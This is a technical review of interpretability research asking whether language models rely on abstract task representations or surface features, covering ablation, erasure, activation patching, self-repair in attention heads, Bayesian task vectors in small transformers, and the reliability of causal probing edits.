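*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) follows a surface feature from the text to the decision in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that generates no text. Laya reads a passage, a question and a list of options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description, and scores each option at a marker token in front of it. The description is supposed to define the option. To test whether Laya relies on the name or the description, the researchers moved every name onto another option's description. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name on 59 percent of 951 questions and the one with the right description on 33 percent.

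They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. On a sample of 320 questions, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9 to 16.2 percent. When the names were in their original places, accuracy stayed at 90 percent. Blocking attention from the markers to the question or the other options in those layers made little difference, so the effect is specific to the names.

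Activation patching shows what happens above those layers. The researchers copied hidden states from a run with the original names into a run with the moved names. The table gives the share of the damage this repaired on two of the four question types.

| States copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
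| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At layer 24, correcting the name tokens has no effect, because nothing later depends on them. The name still determines the answer, but now does so through the marker. Someone who blocked the names only in the top layers would see the answers hardly change, and might conclude that Laya was now using the option's meaning instead of its name.

Further training on examples with misleading names reduced the share of answers that followed the name to 11 percent. When the researchers then blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, that share rose to 56 percent. The retrained model was still using the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them. So a model whose answers stay the same when the wording changes may still be using the wording. The questions were synthetic and the results come from one small model, but the copying they reveal needs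 only ordinary attention.

### What the last position already contains

In principle, the last position of a text-generating model retains the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that such a model almost surely gives different hidden states to any two different texts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the main result concerns the final hidden state at the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input from hidden activations.

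Taken literally, the proof means that no layer discards the surface form. But it doesn't establish how large the differences between states are, and two wordings could produce states too similar for later layers to treat differently. The hypothesis depends on whether later layers use the detail that remains, and blocking attention can't show this because it leaves the last position untouched.

Blocking is more useful when combined with erasure. A researcher could erase "French" from the last position and use blocking to prevent later heads from copying it back from the input. If the model has an abstract representation of the task in its middle layers, it should still correctly answer a question whose answer is a number.

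## Small transformers whose true task is known

In a large language model, researchers have to guess how the model divides up its work. "Give the opposite" looks like a task and French looks like a surface feature, but the model may not separate them that way. Training a small transformer on synthetic data removes this guesswork. The researcher writes a program that picks a hidden task and generates a sequence from it, so the task and surface form are known for every hidden state. Often the researcher can also calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model's prediction with it.

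In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, an early example of this approach, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained three-layer transformers to fill in hidden squares on small boards. Each board showed one or more objects on a plain background. An object was a fixed arrangement of tokens, and one token could belong to several objects. Here the object is the abstract property and the token is the surface feature.

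In the updates from certain attention layers, different tokens of the same object became more similar, while copies of the same token in different objects became less similar. After the last layer, the states grouped by token again. Some objects came in two versions with slightly different tokens, and a probe trained on one version recognised the other perfectly from the attention updates in the last two layers. To test whether the model used these encodings, Ferry and colleagues swapped the parts that encoded objects A and B and checked whether the predicted tokens switched too. They concluded that the encodings were central to the model's decisions. They also found qualitative signs that the encodings were factorised, meaning that the code for one feature stays the same when other features change. Additivity is a measurable version of that idea.

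### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Yan and colleagues measured it in small transformers trained on three kinds of task:

- **Dice.** Each task is a loaded six-sided die, and the sequence is a series of rolls.
- **Regression.** Each task is a list of six weights. The sequence alternates between inputs and outputs, where an output is the weighted sum of the input's six numbers plus noise, and the model predicts the next output.
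- **Markov chains.** Each task is a table of the chances that each of six tokens follows each other one.

The regression model had 16 layers and the others had six. Each model's hidden state had 128 numbers. For the first measurements, each model learnt three tasks of one kind. The researchers estimated a task's vector by averaging the hidden states at late positions in that task's sequences, then subtracting the average over all three tasks.

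At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together explained more than 90 percent of the variation among hidden states in every layer the researchers reported. They then split this explained variation into a task part, a token part and an interaction between the two. The table shows the share due to the interaction, with layers numbered from 0.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
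| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

In the Markov model, task and token are almost perfectly separate at layer 2, but by layer 5 the interaction between them accounts for more than half of the explained variation. In the regression model, the interaction rises from less than 0.001 at layer 4 to 0.117 at layer 14.

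The dice model shows no such rise, probably because the last roll no longer affects the correct prediction once the model has identified the die, so the final layers have no combination of task and token to encode. In a Markov chain, the correct prediction depends on both, because the task determines which transition table applies and the current token determines the row.

The researchers checked this explanation by adding the model's own output scores to the analysis of the Markov model. The scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction in the late layers. They explained about 5 percent of the variation left unexplained by task and token in the first two layers, 36 percent at layer 2 and 86 percent at layer 5. The corresponding figure for the task peaked at about 70 percent in layers 2 and 3 and fell to 42 percent at layer 5. So the late layers turn the task into a prediction, which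 isn't additive, rather than losing it.

### Task vectors as beliefs

Early in a sequence, no model can be sure which task it is seeing. Yan and colleagues propose that the hidden state then contains a weighted mixture of the task vectors:

hidden state ≈ overall mean + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + token part

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors and the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. They also propose that the weights match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each task.

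Suppose the rolls all come from one of two dice, equally likely at the start. One is fair, and the other gives a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. After a single six, the probability that the die is loaded is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167), or 0.75. A second six raises it to 0.90, and a one then lowers it to 0.84. If the proposal is right, the weight on the loaded die's vector should match these probabilities after each roll.

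The weights followed such paths closely in all three kinds of task. At layer 3 of the Markov model, they accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the exact probabilities, compared with 16 percent for weights on random vectors of the same length. The researchers also recovered the task vectors with a clustering method that never used the task labels, so the labels didn't create the pattern.

To test whether the model uses the weights, the researchers overwrote them with random mixtures and compared the output with the ideal prediction for each mixture. In the Markov model, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It fell only to 0.20 when the researchers assigned all three vectors to the wrong tasks, and to 0.09 when they steered towards the single most likely task instead of the mixture. Later layers therefore use these particular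 directions as a graded estimate of how likely each task is.

### Removing the familiar tasks or the new ones

A model that has memorised three dice can work out which of them produced a sequence of rolls. For a new die it needs another method, such as counting how often each face has come up. Yan and colleagues trained further models on three major tasks, which made up 90 percent of the data, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the other 10 percent. With few minor tasks, the models behaved as if every sequence came from a task in training. With many, their predictions were closer to those that counting would give. In the standard Markov model the switch came at about 150 minor tasks. The amount of data per task mattered more than the number of tasks. When each minor task kept a fixed share of the data, the model didn't switch at any number up to 256.

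The researchers then looked for the information that supports the second method. They searched for directions at right angles to the task vectors whose suppression most harmed predictions on minor tasks. The edit was

h′ = h − γPh

where P projects onto the chosen directions. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each edit destroyed, in percent, averaged over middle layers. A value of 100 means that the model predicts no better than it would without context.

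| Task type | Layers | Task vectors suppressed: familiar tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: familiar tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 1–4 | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 2–4 | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Regression | 9–12 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

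Suppressing the task vectors ruins familiar tasks and largely spares new ones, while suppressing the other directions does the reverse. This double dissociation is more convincing than a comparison with random directions, because each edit serves as a control for the other. If the damage came only from feeding later layers unfamiliar states, both edits should have hurt both kinds of task.

The researchers used γ values from 1.5 to 2.5, though, which do more than delete the component (γ = 1). At 2.5, the edit reverses the component's sign and makes it one and a half times as large, which pushes the model away from the right task. That is probably why some losses exceed 100 percent.

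Another experiment, on Markov chains with eight tokens, did use plain removal, taking out one direction at a time. This raised the loss by at most 0.031 nats on new tasks, compared with 0.003 on familiar tasks and almost nothing when random directions were removed. In chains where each token depends on the previous three, the figures were 0.276 for new tasks and 0.002 for familiar ones. The dissociation between new and familiar tasks therefore also appears under plain removal, but the effect is small in the simplest chains.

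The dissociation also depends on depth. At the last layer of the Markov model, suppressing the directions for new tasks reduced the benefit of context by about 113 percent on familiar tasks and about 65 percent on new tasks. The researchers had chosen the layers in the table partly based on such results, so they repeated the dice and Markov experiments with the layers fixed in advance and found the same dissociation under three new random seeds.

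For the abstraction hypothesis, this is good evidence that the task part is necessary and that removing it does specific damage. It doesn't test whether deleting surface features is harmless. When the researchers searched for the directions that support new tasks, they left intact most of those that encode the current token, because removing the token would have hurt predictions on every task that depends on it. The dice model would suit a test of deleting surface features, because it could work without the last roll.

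### Brackets, where no compact summary forms

The additive model fails on a fourth type of task, which uses balanced brackets such as (()()). Each task is one string of 20 brackets, kept in order but scattered among random digits. To predict the next bracket, the transformer has to keep track of the brackets so far.

The exact sequence of brackets so far accounted for all but 2 to 4 percent of the variation in the hidden states. The number of brackets still open, a more compact summary, left 58 to 84 percent unexplained, depending on the layer. Using just two dimensions of the final hidden states, a classifier could tell apart all 35 possible sequences of seven brackets with 98.6 percent accuracy.

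Long memory alone doesn't cause the failure. Yan and colleagues also trained models on chains built from two possible tokens, in which each token depends on the previous ten. The task and the current token left 90 percent of the variation unexplained, but the task and the last ten tokens left only 8 percent, with almost no interaction between the task and those tokens. The scheme works if the researcher treats all ten tokens as the surface part. No fixed number of recent tokens is enough for brackets, because a closing bracket can belong to an opening one arbitrarily far back.

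The bracket model has learnt to carry forward the exact sequence it has seen. Two strings with the same number of open brackets can continue differently, so a model that has memorised particular strings needs the whole sequence to tell them apart. A summary would lose information that the task requires.

### Quiet features

Algorithmic tasks also have a known structure, because researchers can list the intermediate results that a standard solution needs. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten problems, including binary addition and searches through networks. On several, the loss barely moved for a long stretch of training and then dropped abruptly. Probes could already read some intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, while the loss was still flat. The researchers call these quiet features.

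To find out whether a feature mattered, they moved each hidden state x to the nearest point where the probe was undecided:

x* = x − w(w·x + b)/(w·w)

where w holds the probe's weights and b is its constant. The table shows the resulting prediction loss.

| Problem | Feature | No ablation | Feature ablated | Random direction ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | <0.000001 | 0.031 | <0.000001 |
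| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of first number | <0.000001 | <0.000001 | <0.000001 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of first number | <0.000001 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of first number | <0.000001 | 0.003 | <0.000001 |
| Breadth-first search | Points waiting to be explored | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Ablating the carry in 16-bit addition multiplies the loss by about 40 million, but only raises it to 0.031, which is the loss of a model that gives every correct token a probability of 97 percent. The effect on 32-bit addition is much more serious, because a model that guessed every bit would have a loss of only 0.69.

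The next bit of the first number is a direct copy of part of the input. A probe can decode it, but removing it is harmless at 16 bits. The smaller model may not use this copy, or later attention heads may copy the bit from the prompt again. Some of the information may also have survived, because the ablation removes only one direction per position, like a single round of INLP.

The models in the addition rows had near-zero loss, so they had already learned the problem. The ablations therefore show that these features matter in the trained model, but not that they had any effect earlier, while the loss was flat. Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features became harder to read again after the loss had dropped. A model may replace one representation with another as it trains, and a probe for a textbook algorithm's variables could then miss the representation the model ends up using.

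### What makes a shared encoding emerge

The Markov and dice models show what an abstract encoding looks like, but not why a network would learn one instead of memorising separate cases. Li and Webb studied this question in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), using the ABA and ABB patterns that other researchers had used to study Llama 3 70B. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on prompts with one complete example and the first two tokens of another. The models developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama 3 70B.

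To swap one rule for the other, they averaged the hidden states at the example's third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for many ABB prompts, and added the difference between the two averages to a new prompt's state in every layer. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. This is in effect a causal test of additivity, because a high rate means that the rule shifts the hidden state in much the same way whatever the tokens are, and that later computation responds to this shift.

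| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

Good performance does not predict the flip rate. The models trained on 200 prompts failed on new ones. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the models answered new prompts correctly but still had a flip rate of only 5 percent. When every token always played the same role in training, accuracy on similar prompts was also near its maximum, but when Li and Webb reversed the roles, only the models with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

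The comparison between two rules and ten is flawed because the ten rules use five-token patterns (such as ABCBA), while the two rules use three-token ones. The other comparisons don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

Architecture had little effect on the flip rate. It stayed at about 90 percent or higher when the researchers changed how attention works, and a network with no attention at all reached 100 percent, although it took about twice as long to train. Unexpectedly, the flip rate rose later in a larger model. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0 percent when its accuracy levelled off, while a two-layer model had already reached 96 percent at that point. The 12-layer model's rate rose only after much more training. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger one learns first.

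Again, the abstract encoding appears in earlier layers than the answer. The researchers trained a probe on the final position under one rule and tested it under the other. In layers 0 to 4 the probe tracked which token played role A, and after a transition in layers 5 and 6, it tracked which token was the correct answer. The Markov model's late layers similarly re-encode the task as a prediction, though the two studies used different tasks and methods.

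### From small models to large ones

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. The task vectors captured the largest share of a hidden state's variation between 41 and 71 percent of the way through the layers, and the share fell towards the output. The largest weight was on the correct task, out of five, about as often as chance after one example and at least 97 percent of the time after four. Unusual tasks, such as writing the answer backwards, mostly fell outside the space of the familiar ones. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where the task vectors captured 41 percent of the variation for the unusual tasks and 38 percent even for ordinary prose with no task.

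This evidence is observational, because the researchers didn't intervene on the pretrained models. All the prompts had the same layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the task vectors would survive a change of format. Llama 3 8B showed the usual geometry although its median accuracy on the first token of the answer was only 8 percent. Either the scoring doesn't suit that model, or the geometry can appear even when the model doesn't carry out the task.

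The Bayesian interpretation is also less certain for these models, because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for natural text. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read first-person statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from a third to 0.95 over 128 statements. When the researchers mixed 32 statements from two personas, the weight on each persona matched its share of the statements almost exactly. They interpret this as a graded belief, but a running average of the statements would behave the same way. A Bayesian who assumed a single speaker should become nearly certain of the majority persona, unless each statement were very weak evidence.

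Li and Webb's models also shared only some of Llama 3 70B's mechanisms. They lacked the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads that Llama 3 70B uses to apply a rule, and instead applied it by rotating the hidden state over several layers. The researchers suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but haven't tested this.

The finding about diversity may be the most useful one for large models, because it predicts where abstraction should be strong or weak. Training text expresses "opposite of" with thousands of words in many languages, but it mostly expresses "next in order" through a few fixed lists, such as the alphabet and the days of the week. Llama 3.1 70B's poor results with rearranged alphabets are consistent with training on too little variety to require a general rule. So far, this is only an analogy. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical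 language models on text that expresses a relation in few or many forms, then measuring whether one vector can switch the relation on in a form absent from the training text.

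## Why performance can survive a removal without abstraction

Suppose a researcher gives a model a maths problem in French and erases "French" from the hidden states of a middle layer, and the model still gives the right answer. The abstraction hypothesis predicts this result, but so do at least five other explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | What happens in the example | What would expose it |
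| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature survived in nonlinear form | Later perceptrons can still tell French states from English ones | A nonlinear probe trained on the edited states still detects French |
| The model had another copy | Later layers get "French" from a different direction, layer or word | A new probe finds French again further up, and removing all the copies lowers the score |
| Later components compensated | The edit did damage, and other components made up for it | Freezing those components at their original outputs lowers the score |
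| The feature had already done its work | The model needed French only in earlier layers, to understand the problem | Erasing French earlier lowers the score |
| The test couldn't register the loss | The right answer had such a large lead that it still won | The lead shrinks, or a harder test shows a loss |

### Copies within one hidden state

If an edit removes one copy of a feature and later layers read another, performance stays the same even though the model depends on the feature. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found such duplication in BERT in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They split each word's 768-number hidden state after layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half contains about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole state contained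 2.7. If the halves shared no information, the whole would contain 4.8 nats, so about 2.1 nats must be in both.

When a hidden state holds two copies of the same information, an ordinary probe can learn to read one and ignore the other, because one is enough. Tucker and colleagues trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the state at every training step and so forces the probe to use every copy. They then edited hidden states until the probe read a different sentence structure, and ran the rest of the model on the edited states. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", for example, one structure requires "was" and the other "were". Edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's predictions. Edits guided by probes trained with 40 percent of their input hidden had a much larger effect.

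An earlier study found no sign that a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions used grammatical structure, but tests with dropout probes showed clear effects. Inserting the correct structure also improved the model's answers to questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" An edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to do that. Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting structure, so a researcher who chose the most accurate probe would have missed the effect.

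Copies of the same information within one state are a serious problem for edits along a single probe direction, such as the ablations of intermediate results in small addition models, but less so for LEACE, which removes all the linear copies together.

### Copies in other layers

Removing information at one layer leaves copies at other layers intact. BERT recovered much of the word class information that researchers had erased from its lower layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment designed to prevent such recovery. The researchers had found a direction in layer 40 of an 80-layer model that could make its answers derail, and they projected it out at all 80 layers. In one half of the data, 14 answers stopped derailing and 2 started. In the other half, 18 stopped and none started.

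Removing a feature everywhere shows whether the model needs it at all, but not how the copies in different layers are related. They could be independent, or each could be computed from the one before. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tests this by locating the layers at which a model encodes a concept and ablating every possible combination of these encodings (seven combinations for a concept with three encodings). If removing only the shallow encodings weakens the deepest one, it depends on them, and if it stays intact, it is an independent copy. The test measures how well the concept's two classes remain separated, so it shows where the information comes from but not whether the model uses it.

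Ablating single units can't show whether a model has several copies of the same computation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer in which removing any one unit had almost no effect at any depth. In the early layers this was because many units computed the same thing, and in the late layers it was because each concept was spread over many units that did different things. The researchers could tell the two cases apart by the rank of the computation (roughly, the number of independent directions it uses), which rose with depth.

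### Later components can make up for a loss

Self-repair is a change in later components that offsets part of the damage from an ablation. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, gave it its best-known name and studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Late perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which people had suspected of causing self-repair.

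To measure self-repair, one needs a component's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the right token when nothing in between processes it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose the right token has a score (a logit) of 10, and one attention head contributes 4 of that. After the head is ablated, the score is 9. It has dropped by 1 instead of 4, so the self-repair is 3 logits. The table shows one way this could happen.

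| Contribution to the score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ablated head | 4 | 0 |
| A later neuron that opposes the head | −1.5 | 0 |
| A backup head | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Change in normalisation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

Judging by the output alone, the head contributes 1 logit. If the researcher removed the head and froze everything else at its original value, including the normalisation, the score would fall to 6 and the head would seem to contribute 4. Neither figure is the single correct one, since the opposing neuron subtracts 1.5 only because the head adds 4, and together they contribute 2.5 in the intact model.

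Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. A model might barely compensate for the loss of a head on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows, even if no other component responds to the removal. In the table, normalisation multiplies the remaining 8.5 logits by about 1.06. On the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia 160M mattered most, resample ablation shrank the state in 91 percent of cases, mean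 ablation in 99 percent and zero ablation in 100 percent.

Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 4 logits and 3 of them are repaired, 30 percent is 1.2 logits by the first description and 0.9 by the second. Rushing and Nanda counted negative values as 0 and values above 100 percent as 100, and they regard the figure as a rough indication.

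Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally oppose the head. In over 40 percent of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the direct effect of one head in Llama 7B. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't list them once and remove them.

### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the components that take over when others are removed. Their main example is a known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary", and eight others are documented backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much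 damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Their method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed three other heads, the damage was similar but the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads and not to damage in general.

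After the main heads were removed, freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by 0.90 logits, which is direct evidence that these eight heads produced the repair. In other circuits, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the method is much less reliable outside its best-known example.

All these experiments removed components. *The Hydra Effect* left open whether models also repair the loss of a feature, such as the language of a prompt.

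### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that much apparent self-repair comes from later components that were already opposing the ablated one. In their account, the ablation only removes what these components were opposing and doesn't trigger a response to damage.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied it continuously. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. If an experimenter replaces a with the value v, the dose is

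λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its original value and the partner's, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. Below −1, the neuron signals the wrong answer more strongly than the partner does.

With zero or mean ablation, the experimenter can't choose the dose. The example below uses three invented pairs of statements, whose six activations have a mean of 4, and gives the dose for the true statement in each pair.

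| Activation (true, false) | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5.2, 4.8 | −25 | −5 |
| 4, 2 | −3 | 1 |

Mean ablation removes the signal in the top pair, reverses it five times over in the middle pair and leaves it unchanged in the bottom pair. Zero ablation reverses the signal in all three, because zero is lower than any activation this neuron has on a false statement. In the real data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives 1 or −1 with roughly equal probability, since the replacement comes from either a true or a false statement.

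A large dose isn't always a large change in activation, though. Mean ablation changes the neuron's activation by only 1.2 in the middle pair, compared with 2 in the top pair. The dose in the middle pair is large because the neuron's activation hardly differs between the two statements.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict at different doses. (The components were neurons and other single directions that the models' weights link to words for truth or falsity.) For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution E followed a straight line,

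E = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral and γ is the strength of its link to the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the combined margin for the right verdicts by about 2.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the second figure would call it a backup.

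The researchers fitted the lines before measuring the contributions at the half doses, and those contributions fell close to the lines. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed would have shown a flat line and then a jump. Components whose weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, as expected if the link existed before any ablation.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposition between whole layers in ordinary runs, without any ablation. In five of seven model families, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both updates are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers doubled a layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer tended to cancel some directions completely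 and to strengthen others by about half. This suggests that a deletion can also be harmless because the next layer would have cancelled the deleted information anyway.

The dose account partly conflicts with the idea of a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the later heads in the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution rises step by step as one removes more of the main heads, which fits a link that is always active at least as well as one that turns on only after a removal. But they also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that such backups may exist. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and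 the straight-line law fails at large doses.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three components checked. This is consistent with the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda report, because swapping a neuron's signal doesn't shrink the hidden state the way deleting a head does.

The two accounts have the same practical consequence for the abstraction hypothesis. Whether a backup component becomes active or an opposing component weakens, the output can change much less than the removed contribution would suggest. An experimenter can detect the opposing component in the intact model, but can detect a dormant backup only after the removal.

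### Features that have already done their work

A model may use a surface feature early and not need it later. To solve a French maths problem, it has to interpret the French words, but once it has extracted the quantities and the operation, the answer no longer depends on the language, so erasing "French" after that point doesn't hurt performance. This is partly what the hypothesis claims, so it is a competing explanation only if the later layers still depend on the surface feature through something else.

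In the small model Laya, the tokens of a misleading option name no longer mattered in the layers near the top, but the name still determined the answer through a marker it had influenced in earlier layers.

Making the same removal at several depths can show where a model uses a feature. Tucker and colleagues found that BERT was typically more sensitive to edits of sentence structure in its earlier layers. If early removal hurts performance and late removal doesn't, the model used the feature somewhere in between. But performance would survive the late removal whether the model's answer to the French problem was abstract or memorised.

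### Tests that can't register the loss

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. If the right answer leads by 6 logits and an edit reduces that lead by 3, accuracy stays at 100 percent. In the experiments on true and false statements, giving the core neurons their partner's activations removed more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Yet in the three models for which Ahmad and colleagues give detailed figures, the right verdict was still ahead on average, for both true and false statements. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its lead on true statements fell by about 5 logits, to 1.1. Reporting the lead as well as the accuracy would reveal such a loss.

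A test can also be easy because it doesn't require the feature. Tucker and colleagues examined two versions of BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 86 and 93 percent accuracy on their test sets. Changing the grammatical structure in the hidden states never shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. On pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced", where grammar decides the answer, the first version always answered that the second sentence follows, and got 50 percent right. Its 86 percent accuracy on the ordinary test is therefore no evidence that it could handle grammar, and erasing grammar would probably not have changed that score.

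The other version, trained on examples of this type, got 99 percent of these pairs right, but the edits still had no effect. It may have learnt some other cue, or it may use grammar in a form that the probes did not detect.

### When a score falls for another reason

Conversely, a drop in performance does not show that the model needed the deleted feature. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce, which the model was not trained to handle. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the hidden state most.

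Tucker and colleagues may have seen this problem when they inserted the correct sentence structure into the question-answering model. Moderate edits improved its answers, but with the strongest dropout, the largest edits made the results worse again. They suspect that the edited states had become too unlike natural ones. The problem was larger in the model whose upper layers lost access to the prompt. Most of the damage disappeared once those layers could attend to an uninformative start marker.

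Keeping the dose between −1 and 1 reduces this risk, because the edited neuron then stays between two activations that it really has. Some risk remains because a neuron that signals "false" while everything around it signals "true" is an unusual combination, even if each activation is normal by itself.

A score can also fall because the eraser removed task information that was correlated with the feature. If the prompts can't be balanced to remove this correlation, the experimenter can supply labels to the model after the erasure, as in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. If the task label restores performance and the language label doesn't, the eraser probably damaged the task information.

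Finally, a removal can hurt performance without damaging the abstract representation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroed a set of attention heads associated with repetition, and accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 percent. It also measured how closely the concept heads' pattern of similarities between items in the multiple-choice format matched their pattern in the open-ended format. This agreement rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, whereas removing random heads lowered it, so the encoding shared by the two formats remained even though the model answered less accurately.

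## A test that separates use from presence

Some misleading results in erasure experiments come from the edit itself. It helps researchers to check whether the edit removed its target and left everything else unchanged before they interpret the change in the model's answers.

### Grading the edit

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two qualities completeness and selectivity. They measure both with validation probes that read the hidden state before and after the edit. They train these probes on separate data and don't use them to make the edit.

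A removal edit aims to leave no trace of a property's value, while a counterfactual edit changes the value, for example from French to English. Let P be the probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and let δ be the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities). For a property with k possible values,

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − δ(P, certainty of the new value)

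completeness of a removal edit = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P, equal probabilities)

For a property that the edit should spare, let Q be the probe's probabilities. Then

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before)/m

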